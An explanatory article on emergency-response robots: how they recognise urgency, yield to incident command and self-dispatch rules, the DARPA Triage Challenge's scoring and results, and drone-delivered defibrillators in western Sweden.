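# Emergency-response robots: recognising urgency, yielding to emergency procedures and working with authorised responders

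## What an emergency demands of a robot

Emergency-response robots are machines that fire, police, ambulance and rescue services send to scenes where people are or may be in danger. They include tracked vehicles with a gripper arm, drones carrying cameras or defibrillators, and remotely driven water cannons. In Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), a trade-magazine article, the Los Angeles City Fire Department says its robots are most valuable for keeping crews out of conditions they might not survive.

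These robots belong to a wider class called embodied agents, which are machines with a body (a robot, a drone, a vehicle) that sense their surroundings and choose at least some of their own actions. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) surveys the risks of this class, with examples including parcel delivery, security patrols and driverless cars. Most such machines have nothing to do with emergencies until one happens in front of them. Reports of driverless cars blocking ambulances and fire engines make up much of the recent field evidence on machines that fail to get out of the way.

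An emergency calls for three abilities:

- Recognising urgency means working out from sensor data that a situation is an emergency, for instance that a man on the floor has collapsed and is not asleep.
- Yielding means stopping, moving away or giving up a task so that an emergency procedure can go ahead.
- Coordinating means working with authorised responders, the people with legal or delegated authority at the scene: finding out who they are, taking instructions from them, and giving them information they can use.

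A machine can have any one of these and lack the rest. A hospital delivery cart wired to the building's fire alarm can move out of the corridor every time the alarm sounds without any model of what a fire is. A camera system may spot a collapsed worker within a second but have no way to alert anyone. A car may correctly detect a siren and stop at once, but block the entrance that the fire engine needs.

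### Sent or merely present, driven or autonomous

A robot is part of an emergency response if the people running the response asked for it, know where it is and have given it a task. Otherwise, it is not part of the response, even if its owner thinks it might be useful.

A German case illustrates the first situation. In November 2024 a fire damaged a chemical plant, and two weeks later a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas was found in one of the reactors. The plant halted production and kept people about 200 metres away. The plan was to let an inert gas into the reactor by opening a valve beside it, but moving the valve could set off an explosion. In *Lessons from the Field*, Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe how their robotic task force did the job after receiving a request. On the morning of the deployment, the team met the company's crisis managers and agreed with them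 to send the robot to the upper floor, confirm that it was at the right reactor, and turn the valve by at least 45 degrees. The team rehearsed on a similar valve in another building and fitted the robot with a longer tool from the company's locksmith shop. During the run, a member of the plant's crisis team guided the operators and identified the reactor in the camera images. The approach took about ten minutes, and the robot opened the valve.

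A remote operator made the moment-to-moment decisions, so the robot did not have to recognise anything itself. The reasons for using teleoperation were mostly practical. The researchers had a sensor module with software to assist the operator, but it needed a Wi-Fi link that they could not set up over that distance in time, and its housing would not have withstood the corrosive air. Only the manufacturer's low-bandwidth radio reached the building, using two repeaters on neighbouring roofs. Poor radio reception also ended the flight of an indoor drone meant to provide a second view.

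A teleoperated robot stays under human control while its communication link works. An autonomous robot, which chooses its own actions, can continue without a link, but someone must decide beforehand what it will do. Most robots combine the two approaches, and even a teleoperated drone needs lost-link behaviour, a programmed response to losing contact with its operator.

Whether a robot is part of an emergency response does not depend on how autonomous it is. A mapping drone that a fire service launches on an automatic route is part of the response though largely autonomous, while a hobbyist's teleoperated drone over a wildfire is not.

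### The Incident Command System

Emergency services agree in advance on who will be in charge of a scene. In the United States they use the Incident Command System, the on-scene part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS). NIMS evolved from FIRESCOPE, a Californian firefighting programme of the 1970s. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) course *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*, NIMS covers every incident from traffic accidents to major disasters, so it already applies when a delivery robot arrives at a two-car crash.

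One incident commander sets the objectives and is responsible for resources and safety. When several services or jurisdictions respond, they can form a unified command, setting objectives jointly while each keeps authority over its own people. Below that level, each person reports to only one supervisor, and FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics* suggests about five subordinates per supervisor. The single-supervisor rule is meant to prevent conflicting orders, but a commercial robot effectively has a second supervisor in its company's control room unless someone has settled in advance whose instructions take priority.

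Resources, which include people and equipment, should deploy only when the appropriate authority has requested and dispatched them. They check in when they arrive. The older glossary archived as *Resource Center Home Help* lists check-in locations, including the command post, staging areas and helibases. The command then tracks each resource's location until it checks out.

The system also divides up space. In California's standard terminology, a "hard closure" shuts an area to all traffic except fire and law enforcement, according to the state emergency office's *Hi Lo Training Alert* (Cal OES, 2024). *Two-Layer Voronoi Coverage Control for Hybrid Aerial-Ground Robot Teams in Emergency Response* (2025) reports that the staging area at a chemical spill is often 500 to 1,000 metres from the incident, in what responders call the cold zone. It also reports that specialised ground robots often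 take so long to arrive that crews go in themselves, despite the greater risk.

Evacuation signals are harder for a machine to recognise than perimeters because they vary. In many US fire departments, the order to leave a building is three short blasts of an air horn, repeated three times. But there is no national guideline, according to Jalopnik's *If You Hear A Fire Truck Honk Three Times*, and some departments repeat the blasts only twice or run a siren for 30 seconds. The public gets a different signal, such as the two-tone "Hi-Lo" siren that the Jeffco Sheriff, a county sheriff's office in Colorado, uses to tell people to leave the area immediately. A vehicle that treats every siren as an approaching ambulance would wrongly pull over and wait when it heard the Hi-Lo.

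*Emergency Evacuation Signal*, a guideline from the Muskoka Lakes fire department in Canada, tells crews inside a structure to leave at once on the signal and abandon unnecessary equipment. A robot stopped in a stairwell at that moment may be left there, on the crew's way out.

### Why an unannounced robot is a hazard

Fire chiefs worried about uninvited help, which they called self-dispatch, long before drones. The International Association of Fire Chiefs' 2002 position, *Practice of Self-Dispatch Among Emergency Response Personnel*, describes how unrequested crews block roads, do not know the plan, and force the commander to take people off the emergency to manage them. They also make the record of who is on the scene unreliable, which endangers all the responders there, as MEL Safety Institute's *EMS Accountability at Emergency Scenes* (2023) warns. FEMA's *Unrequested Resources* cautions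 that the risks of using such help may outweigh the advantages even when it is trained and capable, and that the agency that accepts it may become liable for accidents.

All of this applies to robots too, with an added difficulty. A commander can tell an uninvited volunteer to stand by the truck, but may have nobody to instruct when a drone appears.

*Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), a US Forest Service article, counts 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, 184 of them at the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles. When someone sights an unauthorised drone, the fire manager must close the airspace to every aircraft supporting the firefight, including medical evacuation flights, and a pause can last up to 15 minutes. Pilots cannot see these drones on their instruments. On 9 January 2025, one struck a water-dropping aircraft at the Palisades fire and left a three-by-six-inch hole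 in its wing. The aircraft landed safely, but California's fire agency said the collision temporarily grounded all aircraft on that fire (Daleo, in the aviation magazine *Flying*). A drone that loses its link may also fall on the crews below, a risk highlighted in *UAS Incursions*, guidance from the US wildfire coordinating group (NWCG).

Most of the harm here happens without any contact. A single drone whose position and purpose are unknown is enough to stop the work, because the commander has to plan for the worst thing it might do. Avitt notes that the Forest Service increased its own drone flights on active incidents by 2,483% between 2019 and 2025, so the objection is evidently only to drones outside the command structure.

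### Recognising urgency is a decision under uncertainty

A robot's camera shows a man lying on the pavement at noon. He may have had a cardiac arrest or he may be sunbathing, and the robot can at best estimate the probability that this is an emergency. It has to act on that estimate, and driving on is also an action. It can err by treating a real emergency as normal (a missed emergency) or a normal situation as an emergency (a false alarm).

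The two errors are rarely equally harmful. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if it suits the less likely situation. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

For the robot, let $p$ be the probability of an emergency, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the robot treats the situation as an emergency, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. If it treats the situation as normal, the expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Raising the alarm is the better choice when

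$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{missed}},$$

and collecting the terms in $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wasted ambulance trip does 1 unit of harm and leaving a real casualty does 99. The robot should then call for help when the probability of a real casualty is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it estimates a 5% chance that the man on the pavement is a casualty, the expected harm is 0.95 from calling and 4.95 from driving on, so it should call even though he is probably fine.

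The threshold belongs to the action and not to the robot. If pulling aside for a possible ambulance costs only 0.1 units, and failing to do so for a real one costs 99, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. Yielding should therefore take much less evidence than summoning help. (Triage, the sorting of casualties by how urgently each needs care, requires a ranking and so more than one cut-off.)

Off-the-shelf classifiers do not behave this way by default. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, and so in effect use a threshold of 50%. When one class is rare, some label everything as the common class. If one scene in a thousand is an emergency, a robot that never raises an alarm still classifies 99.9% of scenes correctly.

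Rarity also distorts the probability itself. Suppose that engineers train a detector on pictures of which half show emergencies, and it reports 90% for the man on the pavement. On a street where one scene in a thousand is an emergency, Elkan's correction for the changed base rate turns that 90% into about 0.9%, just under the 1% threshold. (This assumes that emergencies and ordinary scenes each look the same on the street as they did in training.)

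Suppose a fleet of these robots meets 1,000 scenes a day and correctly gives each a 5% chance of being a real emergency. Every scene clears the threshold, so the ambulance service gets 50 real calls and 950 false ones. Crews on a wasted trip can't help anyone else, so one more false alarm does more harm. If that harm rises from 1 unit to 11, the threshold becomes 11/(11 + 99), or 10%, and a 5% chance no longer justifies a call. No one can set the threshold properly by looking at a single robot, because the harm of a false alarm depends on how many alarms the whole fleet raises. Dispatchers may also stop believing the robots. If they ignore half the alarms at random, half of the real casualties reported by the robots get no help.

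A better threshold cannot correct a bad probability, though, and recent evidence suggests that some vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) produce bad ones. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two open models on 355 pairs of construction scenes, with the same worker near an excavator in one scene and safely far from it in the other. One model classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and the other classified all of them as hazardous. The main problem was that the presence of a worker and an excavator together raised the danger score more than the distance between them did, by a factor of 2.4 in one model and 3.2 in the other. Both models did register position. Zhou could read the worker's position relative to the machine from their internal states, and they usually scored the near scene as more dangerous than the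 far one. For one of the models, making the answer depend on this internal record of position raised the share of safe scenes correctly classified as safe from 36% to 58% without missing more hazards, a larger improvement than shifting the threshold achieved.

These were small models judging one hazard in edited images, with no robot involved, so the percentages will not transfer to robots, but the mechanism might. For example, the combination of a person on the ground and a nearby police car could trigger the same response.

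### Ways to fail

Robots can fail at an emergency in at least seven ways, and a single incident may involve several of them:

- Missed emergency: the robot carries on as normal while someone needs help.
- False alarm: the robot calls for help, or stops, when nothing is wrong.
- Obstruction: a working robot stands or drives where responders need to be.
- Refusing the right person: an authorised responder gives an instruction and the robot does not follow it.
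- Obeying the wrong person: the robot follows someone with no authority at the scene.
- Misleading responders or victims: the robot gives out false information, or leads people the wrong way, and they act on it.
- Breaking down in the way: the robot loses power, contact or mobility, and responders have to work around it or move it.

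## Robots that find and sort casualties: the DARPA Triage Challenge

After a bus crash or a bombing, responders must decide whom to treat first. When two medics face two dozen casualties, some may die before the medics can work that out. Between November 2023 and November 2026, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran a prize competition called the DARPA Triage Challenge. Teams built robots to search a scene and sort the casualties before medics reached them.

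### How medics sort casualties

Many American ambulance crews use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a method that dates from 1980s California. It takes less than a minute per casualty and ends in one of four colours:

1. The medic calls out that everyone who can walk should go to a meeting point. Those who do are green, meaning minor.
2. The medic checks whether each remaining casualty is breathing and, if not, tilts the head back to open the airway. A casualty who then breathes is red, meaning immediate. One who still does not is black, meaning dead or beyond help.
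3. A casualty breathing more than 30 times a minute is red.
4. A casualty with no pulse at the wrist is red.
5. A casualty who cannot follow a simple instruction, such as "squeeze my hand", is red.
6. Anyone left is yellow, meaning that treatment can wait.

During this round the medic treats only blocked airways and heavy bleeding.

Three invented casualties of a car crash show how this sorting works. Anna sits against a wheel with a broken shin. She is breathing 24 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the medic's hand, so she is yellow. Boris is not breathing, but he starts again when the medic tilts his head, so he is red. Carla walks to the meeting point with blood running through her fingers. The first step makes her green because she can walk, although she may be bleeding to death, which is one reason crews recheck the green group.

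Another common method, SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport), starts with a coarser sort. The medic asks people to walk, then to wave, and goes first to those who do neither. A robot with a loudspeaker and a camera could do this first sort from a distance.

The categories in DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) depend on how long a casualty can wait. A casualty with life-threatening bleeding needs help within 5 minutes, and one with a life-threatening airway or breathing problem within 10. Non-urgent casualties, whether or not they can walk, should survive at least 25 minutes without help. Casualties count as dead if they have no detectable vital signs and do not respond. Carla is urgent under this scheme because of her bleeding, even though she can walk.

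Boris is harder to classify because he is not breathing, and DARPA's signs of respiratory distress are all forms of laboured, noisy or rapid breathing. A medic can find out within seconds whether he is red or black by moving his head, but DARPA's robots are not allowed to touch him. If their sensors also miss his heartbeat, he meets the definition of dead.

### What a robot can measure without touching

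A camera can detect a heartbeat because each beat pushes a little more blood into the skin, which absorbs slightly more light. The change is too small to see. Software averages the colour of the face over thousands of pixels in each frame to cancel much of the noise, then looks for a regular rise and fall at a plausible pulse rate. For example, a rhythm of 1.5 cycles per second means 90 beats a minute.

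RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, did this with a camera under a robot dog's gripper, and used a 3D camera to follow the chest as it rose and fell. This description comes from UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej*, a Polish-language summary of an Ars Technica report.

Both signals are weak. A casualty who shivers or turns his head changes the brightness of his face by more than his heartbeat does, soot or blood can cover the skin, and a thick coat hides the chest. Darker skin also tends to give a weaker colour signal. DARPA accepted a heart rate within 5 beats a minute of the true value over the preceding 10 seconds, and a breathing rate within 3 breaths a minute over the preceding 60. Counting whole beats for 10 seconds and multiplying by six can give an error of almost 6 beats a minute, so the software has to time the beats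 more precisely. To make some allowance for the difficulty, the competition let a robot ask an actor to keep still for up to 30 seconds in the vital-signs test, and let a team qualify for the prize by getting both rates right in only three casualties.

DARPA defined severe haemorrhage as blood that oozes, squirts or pools, or blood on at least four regions of the body. A wound in the back can bleed into the ground or a jacket without showing, so medics cut off clothing and roll casualties over. A robot that has to stay two metres away cannot do this. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a RoboScout rehearsal in which a medic, James Martin, went to a manikin with a severed arm. He was cutting off its clothes to apply a tourniquet when blood spurted from a second wound high on its thigh.

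The robots talk to casualties to test their alertness. WTOP News' *Can AI turn a robot dog into a first responder?* (2025) shows RoboScout's dog using a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) to ask a manikin what happened. It can also shout for a medic if it assesses a casualty as critical. Under DARPA's definitions, a casualty who makes no sound after two spoken prompts and does not move a limb is unresponsive, and goes to the top of the evacuation list if alive. A robot might mistakenly label a deaf casualty lying still, or one who does not speak English, as unresponsive, which would waste a medic's trip but leave nobody behind. It would be more dangerous to treat a sensible answer as a sign that a casualty is stable, because someone bleeding internally may not yet be confused.

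Robots that talk to casualties can also mislead them. In the rehearsal that Tucker watched, one robot dog told a casualty, "A medic will be here soon", and moved on. There were only two medics for two dozen people, so help might not have come soon. A casualty who believes such a message may decide not to crawl towards help or tie off his own wound.

RoboScout combines several sensors because none is good enough alone. Derek Paley, the team's leader, told WTOP News that an "inference engine" accumulates evidence from several robots, sensors and algorithms. The simplest such calculation multiplies odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one casualty in ten is bleeding severely, or odds of 1 to 9. A drone's detector is four times as likely to fire for a casualty who is bleeding severely as for one who isn't, so its alarm raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. If a robot dog's camera then fires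 too, with a ratio of five, the odds become 20 to 9, or 69%. This only works if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If both react to the same red jacket, the second alarm adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 31%, but the medic's map still shows a red pin based on the 69% figure.

### From 2024 to the rules for the final

DARPA held one main event a year for robot teams, in mock disasters with actors and manikins. *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, won in both 2024 and 2025. Battelle's system is called DART (Drone-Assisted Rapid Triage). The University of Maryland's RoboScout was the best university team in both years. Another team, Chiron, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. Its principal scientist, Kimberly Elenberg, told CBS News that the team wanted full autonomy,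 including inferring a pattern of injury from physical signs (*Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Pitt developing robots*).

In 2025 the robots had to work without human control on two courses, the crash of a C-130 transport plane and a night ambush. DARPA's *Systems Competition* gives the scores, of which these are the top six:

| Team | Total | One course | The other course |
|---|---|---|---|
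| DART | 728 | 536 | 192 |
| RoboScout | 630 | 383 | 247 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 546 | 267 | 279 |
| PRONTO (University of Pennsylvania) | 483 | 321 | 162 |
| UAS-DTU | 387 | 109 | 278 |
| Chiron | 357 | 176 | 181 |

DART owed its overall win to one run. On the other course it came fourth, behind Coordinated Robotics, UAS-DTU and RoboScout. RoboScout received an award for finding the most casualties, although DART scored more points overall. Each team had only two runs, so the table is weak evidence about which system a fire department should buy.

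Medics worked with the teams for the first time at a special event that year, according to DARPA (2025), and for the 2026 final this became the main contest. Teams first went through four tests, called gates:

- Gate 1: find as many casualties as possible in 15 minutes.
- Gate 2: put casualties into the right first-pass category within 5 minutes, with their locations already given.
- Gate 3: report injuries, alertness and priority for evacuation.
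- Gate 4: measure heart rate and breathing rate.

The best four teams could then enter the human-machine teaming lane, where robots and medics share the task and DARPA scores the joint result. Drones search first, and ground robots follow. The medics enter after ten minutes, with the robots' findings on phones strapped to their chests. The simulated casualties can then start to get worse. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury has a set time of death, and DARPA counts them as treated if a medic reaches them early enough. Near the end, the team also chooses 4 to 12 casualties for the first evacuation vehicles.

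The challenge has strict safety rules for robots, whereas most real emergencies have no agreed rules for them yet. A ground robot must stay at least 2 metres from every casualty. A drone's minimum distance depends on its weight, from 1 metre if it weighs under 175 grams to 10 metres if it weighs over 5 kilograms, and it may not hover directly over anyone. If a robot hits a casualty, the run ends. Small drones inside buildings must land where they are if they lose contact with their operators, because the usual response, flying back to the start, would probably end in a crash.

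Each team has a wireless stop for its robots, DARPA has its own wireless stop for all ground robots, and any robot over 10 kilograms has a red button that must bring it to rest within 5 seconds. DARPA's wireless stop must pause a robot without cutting its power, so that a robot dog does not collapse, possibly onto someone. An incident commander would need a similar stop that works on every robot at the scene, whichever company owns it.

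DARPA's staff wear yellow vests and helmets and, where safety allows, stand in marked zones that hold no casualties, so that robots do not report them as victims. Bystanders at a real scene would not be marked or separated in this way, and they kneel, sit down in shock and lie next to injured relatives.

### What the penalties reward

DARPA took points away for wrong reports in order to discourage guessing. In 2025 a correct answer on whether a casualty had severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one cost 2. If a robot estimates that its answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score is

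$$4p - 2(1-p) = 6p - 2,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one third. But the only possible answers were "present" and "absent", and one of the two always has a probability of at least one half. A team therefore gained by answering every time, and even a coin toss earned 1 point on average.

The scoring also penalised missed bleeds and false alarms equally. If a robot estimates a 30% chance that a casualty has severe bleeding, reporting "absent" has an expected score of 2.2 points and reporting "present" has one of −0.2, so a team trying to maximise its score would report no bleeding. Missing a bleed does far more harm than a needless check, so the cut-off for reporting "present" should be far below the 50% that maximises the score.

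Speed earned only a small bonus in 2025, at most 3 points for locating a casualty in the first five minutes. For the final, DARPA built it into the main formula for the first two gates. At Gate 1 the formula is

$$S_1 = 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T}(L_i - 0.5\,K_i)}{C\,T}\right),$$

rounded to a whole number. Here $C$ is the number of casualties and $T$ the number of five-second intervals in the run, while $L_i$ and $K_i$ are the real casualties and false alarms reported by interval $i$. With ten casualties, a find at the very start is worth 10 points and one at half-time is worth 5. A false alarm at the same moments costs 5 and 2.5. It pays to report a shape on the ground once the chance that it is a casualty exceeds one third. (DARPA also capped the number of reports without telling teams the cap, which gives a reason to hold the doubtful ones back.)

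Gate 2 uses the same formula for categories, and a team gets one report per casualty with no revisions, so it can gain by waiting. If a robot is 60% sure of a category at the start, reporting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 of the maximum for that casualty. If another minute of observation would make it 90% sure, the expected value rises to 0.85, or 0.68 after the deduction for using one of the five minutes. In real triage, a medic can call someone yellow now and red three minutes later, and a triage robot for real use should do the same.

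Every wrong category at Gate 2 loses the same half point, so mistaking a casualty who can walk for one who cannot is penalised as heavily as calling a bleeding woman dead. Wrong answers about alertness or evacuation priority at Gate 3, and about vital signs at Gate 4, are penalised no more than blanks, so teams have no reason to leave those fields empty. A team that builds for these two gates will build a machine that always gives an answer, even though a medic would often find "could not measure" more useful.

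The medic lane comes closer to measuring what matters, although treating casualties in time counts for only 20% of the basic score. Fast location and fast first-pass sorting by the machines count for 25% each, and the two evacuation measures for 15% each. A team also gets 15 extra points if its robots run autonomously for at least 60% of the time, as many as it would get for treating in time three quarters of the casualties who would otherwise have died.

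### The final of November 2026

The final took place at Disaster City, a training ground in College Station, Texas, and ended on 13 November. The scenarios included a military compound, a residential area after a tornado and an attack on critical infrastructure. RoboScout won the top prize of $1.5 million and another $12,500 for the most accurate vital-sign readings, according to Herschbach (2026), who writes for the University of Maryland. It came from behind to beat DART.

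Tucker describes how medics used the system in the rehearsal, held at a training site in Virginia a few months earlier. The organisers staged a 13-vehicle pile-up with about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three robot dogs searched it for ten minutes while Martin and his partner watched a map on their tablets. Red pins marked casualties with high need, yellow pins those with lower need and black pins the dead. Photographs and details followed as the robots sent them. Martin read out a yellow pin with no images yet, then a casualty with a haemorrhage and respiratory distress, then one with an amputation, closed eyes and no speech or movement. He and his partner divided the numbered casualties between them before they ran in. Martin afterwards called the advance assessment with live pictures "game-changing".

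The most striking figures from the final are second-hand, from UA.News's summary of the Ars Technica report. In the semi-final, RoboScout worked with two medics in two 25-minute scenarios, a daytime tornado at an open market and a night attack on a base. According to the summary, the robots and medics found every casualty that the organisers had placed, while a baseline group of medics without robots found about half. The team also reportedly detected three casualties who looked stable at first but were getting worse from internal bleeding. Operators drove the robots manually for almost 40% of each run.

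DARPA required 60% autonomy both for its bonus and for entry to the medic lane, and did not reward any more than that. A team that steers by hand for just under 40% of a run is using its full allowance, so the figure does not show how the robots would manage alone. DARPA also banned human help with the triage itself, so operators could not mark a casualty on an image or confirm a category.

The pilots could, however, watch the live camera feed and choose where the robot went and where to point its sensors. A pilot who notices a shoe under a truck and drives the robot dog over to look has helped find the casualty. RoboScout's success in finding everyone therefore reflects the combined performance of robots, medics and skilled pilots. A fire department that bought the robots but lacked skilled pilots might get a worse result.

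### How far the result carries over

The comparison with unaided medics is too weak to support the claim by Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, who told the finalists that they had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The drones search for ten minutes before the medics go in, so in a 25-minute scenario the machines have 25 minutes to find people. If the baseline medics also entered at minute ten, they had only 15. If they entered at the start, they had the same time but far fewer searchers, since a team in the medic lane may use up to ten robots and a crew of six. Either way, any difference in results could have several causes. A third group, with medics and one ordinary camera drone flown by hand, would show how much the automated triage adds to an aerial view.

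A competition like this also has few runs and medic teams, which limits how well it can compare systems. If a course held a dozen casualties or more, luck with individual casualties would not explain why one team found all of them and others found half. But casualties on one course share the same darkness, walls and smoke, so the gap could still depend on that course's conditions. DARPA's last two teams met in a single championship run. DART had dropped from first to fourth between courses in 2025, so one run is weak evidence that RoboScout is the better system.

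Still, the direction of the result is believable, because drones can keep searching while a medic stops to tie a tourniquet. The claim that robots help medics find people is better supported than the claim that they diagnose them well, which needs more evidence because the casualties were actors and manikins.

An actor can moan, gasp and lie still, and make-up can supply the blood, but he cannot raise his pulse to match an invented wound. In a person losing blood, a fast pulse, pale skin, quick breathing and confusion tend to appear together. An actor may show some of these signs while his heart rate stays that of a healthy person at rest. Software trained on such data may learn to ignore the pulse as a sign of bleeding, or to rely on the look of stage blood. The three casualties with internal bleeding are the hardest to interpret, because somebody had to script their decline, and the robots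 may have picked up signs that real patients show later or not at all. Jeremy Pamplin, a doctor and the DARPA programme manager, cautioned that the teams trained their models mainly in simulated conditions and still have to check them on data from real trauma patients, UA.News reports.

DARPA's minimum standards also allow many errors. A team could win the Gate 2 prize with 60% of its first-pass categories correct, and the Gate 3 prize with 60% of its evacuation priorities correct. The winners may have done much better, but a fire chief can't assume so from the prize alone.

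To see how much harm a wrong label would do, suppose two medics have 24 casualties to visit, at one minute each, and one casualty, Dev, will bleed to death unless somebody reaches him within 5 minutes. Together, the medics can make ten visits in that time.

- With no labels and a random order, Dev's chance is 10 in 24, or 42%.
- If the robots label him red, along with a few others, he is safe.
- If they label him yellow and six other people red, the reds take up the first 3 minutes. That leaves four visits in time among the other 18 casualties, so his chance falls to 22%.
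- If they label him black, the medics may not come at all.

On these numbers, the labels save more people like Dev than they lose if the robots correctly flag at least a quarter of them and label the rest yellow. Real medics look and listen, so they do better than a random order, and robots would have to flag more than a quarter to improve on that. A moderately accurate system could do so, but a mislabelled Dev would have about half the chance of surviving that he would have had without any robots. Average accuracy doesn't show this harm, so the number to ask for is the share of dying casualties whom the system labels as able to wait.

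A black label deserves particular suspicion because "no detectable vitals" can result from a sensor problem, such as dust on a lens. DARPA's evacuation list puts the dead in the same lowest class as people who can walk. That priority is appropriate for the dead, but a mistaken black label would be fatal for Boris, whose airway is blocked.

### Who should make the final decision

In DARPA's competition, the machine assigns each casualty's category with no human check, and the medic decides where to go. The medic formally has the last word, but if the map shows 24 pins and the medic has seen none of the people, they have no independent information for overruling the machine and will usually choose the first visit by pin colour. Medics may also trust the pins more than they should.

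The case for giving machines more authority is strongest where no medic can come, because if no human is available to decide, requiring a human decision leaves casualties untreated. Military Times' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026) reports that DARPA predicts large wars will bring mass casualties, late evacuation and too few medical staff. The agency wants swarms of small robots that can assess wounds, drag a soldier 10 metres onto a litter, inject drugs and clamp themselves round a limb as a tourniquet. It makes a similar argument for collapsed buildings and chemical spills, where rescuers might become casualties themselves.

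Software may also be more consistent than a tired medic on the twentieth casualty of the night, and no medic can watch 24 people at once for signs that one is getting worse.

However, the software is unproven on real wounds, it cannot touch or turn anyone, and it repeats its mistakes. A medic who misjudges one casualty may judge the next correctly, but a system that misreads dark clothing will misread everyone wearing it at every scene. Responsibility for errors is also harder to assign. Medics follow protocols that a physician has approved, and a service can ask a medic to explain a choice. A wrong pin could be blamed on the medic who followed it, the fire service that bought the software, or the engineer who chose the cut-off between red and yellow, perhaps two years earlier and without thinking of it as a medical decision.

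The physician who approves a service's triage protocol should also approve the robot's cut-offs, knowing how many missed casualties and false alarms to expect from each. The medic should then be responsible for how she acts on the evidence she has, so she needs to be given some. DARPA required teams to attach a picture to every casualty report. A medic who can see a photograph and the words "breathing not measured" can question a yellow pin.

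Separating triage decisions by the harm a mistake could do resolves much of the dispute about autonomy. A robot can safely raise a casualty's priority by itself, because the worst outcome is usually a wasted minute. Lowering someone's priority can kill them, so that label should stay provisional until a medic is free to confirm it, and robots should return to check in the meantime. A robot that cannot open an airway should not declare anyone dead. It should report at most "no signs found", and a medic should still go and look.

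A robot that treats casualties without a medic needs to meet an even higher standard. A medic who arrives ten minutes later can remove an unnecessary tourniquet but not an injected drug. DARPA plans to test its robot medics first in laboratory demonstrations or on manikins, then on cadavers, animals or training dummies. A robot that passed those tests would still have no record with living patients. It would be sensible to let it act alone first on a visibly bleeding limb, when no human can get there in time.

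## Drones sent to emergency calls

Unlike DARPA's robots, which searched with medics close behind them, a drone sent to an emergency call may arrive before any responder, when only a frightened relative and perhaps a neighbour can use what it brings.

The defibrillator drone is the most closely studied example. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless someone compresses the chest (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR). If the heart is quivering chaotically, an electric shock may restore a normal rhythm. An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device that reads the heart's rhythm through two pads, works out whether a shock could help, and gives the user spoken instructions. About one patient in ten survives an arrest outside hospital, and each minute without treatment lowers the chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10%. Most arrests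 happen at home, where an AED is rarely nearby.

### One call in western Sweden

On 9 December 2021 a 71-year-old man collapsed while shovelling snow outside his house. His wife found him, and an emergency physician who happened to be passing began chest compressions. Schierbeck, Svensson and Claesson (2022), in *Use of a Drone-Delivered Automated External Defibrillator in an Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, give the times to the second:

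| Time | What happened | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:43 | The dispatch centre answered and recognised a cardiac arrest | Dispatcher |
| 10:05:28 | The drone's pilot received an alert | Software, using the call's location and the dispatcher's classification |
| About 20 seconds later | Air traffic control approved the flight | Controller, at the pilot's request |
| 10:06:51 | The drone took off and flew 673 metres | Software, with the pilot watching |
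| 10:08:46 | The AED reached the ground, 10 metres from the patient | Pilot, who chose the spot and lowered it by winch from 30 metres |
| 10:10:18 | The physician attached the AED after a neighbour fetched it | Bystanders |
| 10:10:58 | The patient received a first shock | The AED judged the rhythm and the physician gave the shock |

The software sends an alert and flies a route, while people make the decisions that could put the drone in a helicopter's path or drop its load on someone. Automation still saves time at the start. The dispatch centre sends ambulances manually, and in this case the drone's alert went out 11 seconds before the ambulance's.

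An ambulance pulled up 67 seconds after the AED landed, but the crew needed another 1 minute 49 seconds to put on protective equipment and reach the patient. The first shock came 44 seconds before they reached him. He woke on the way to hospital after three more shocks and recovered fully. The researchers are unsure whether the drone changed the outcome and think the physician's prompt compressions probably mattered.

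### What happened to 211 alerts

That call was part of a study of five drones covering about 200,000 people around Gothenburg and Trollhättan. In *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival*, Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2023) followed every alert from April 2021 to May 2022, except during a two-month pause for a change in aviation rules. They compared the drone's delivery time with the ambulance's arrival time on the same call. They excluded young children, injuries, and arrests that an ambulance crew had witnessed.

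| Stage reached | All alerts | Cardiac arrests that crews treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 211 | 68 |
| Drone took off | 72 | not reported |
| AED delivered | 58 | 24 |
| Delivered before the ambulance arrived | 37 | 18 |
| AED attached before the ambulance arrived | 6 | 6 |
| Shock given | 2 | 2 |
| Patient alive after 30 days | 1 | 1 |

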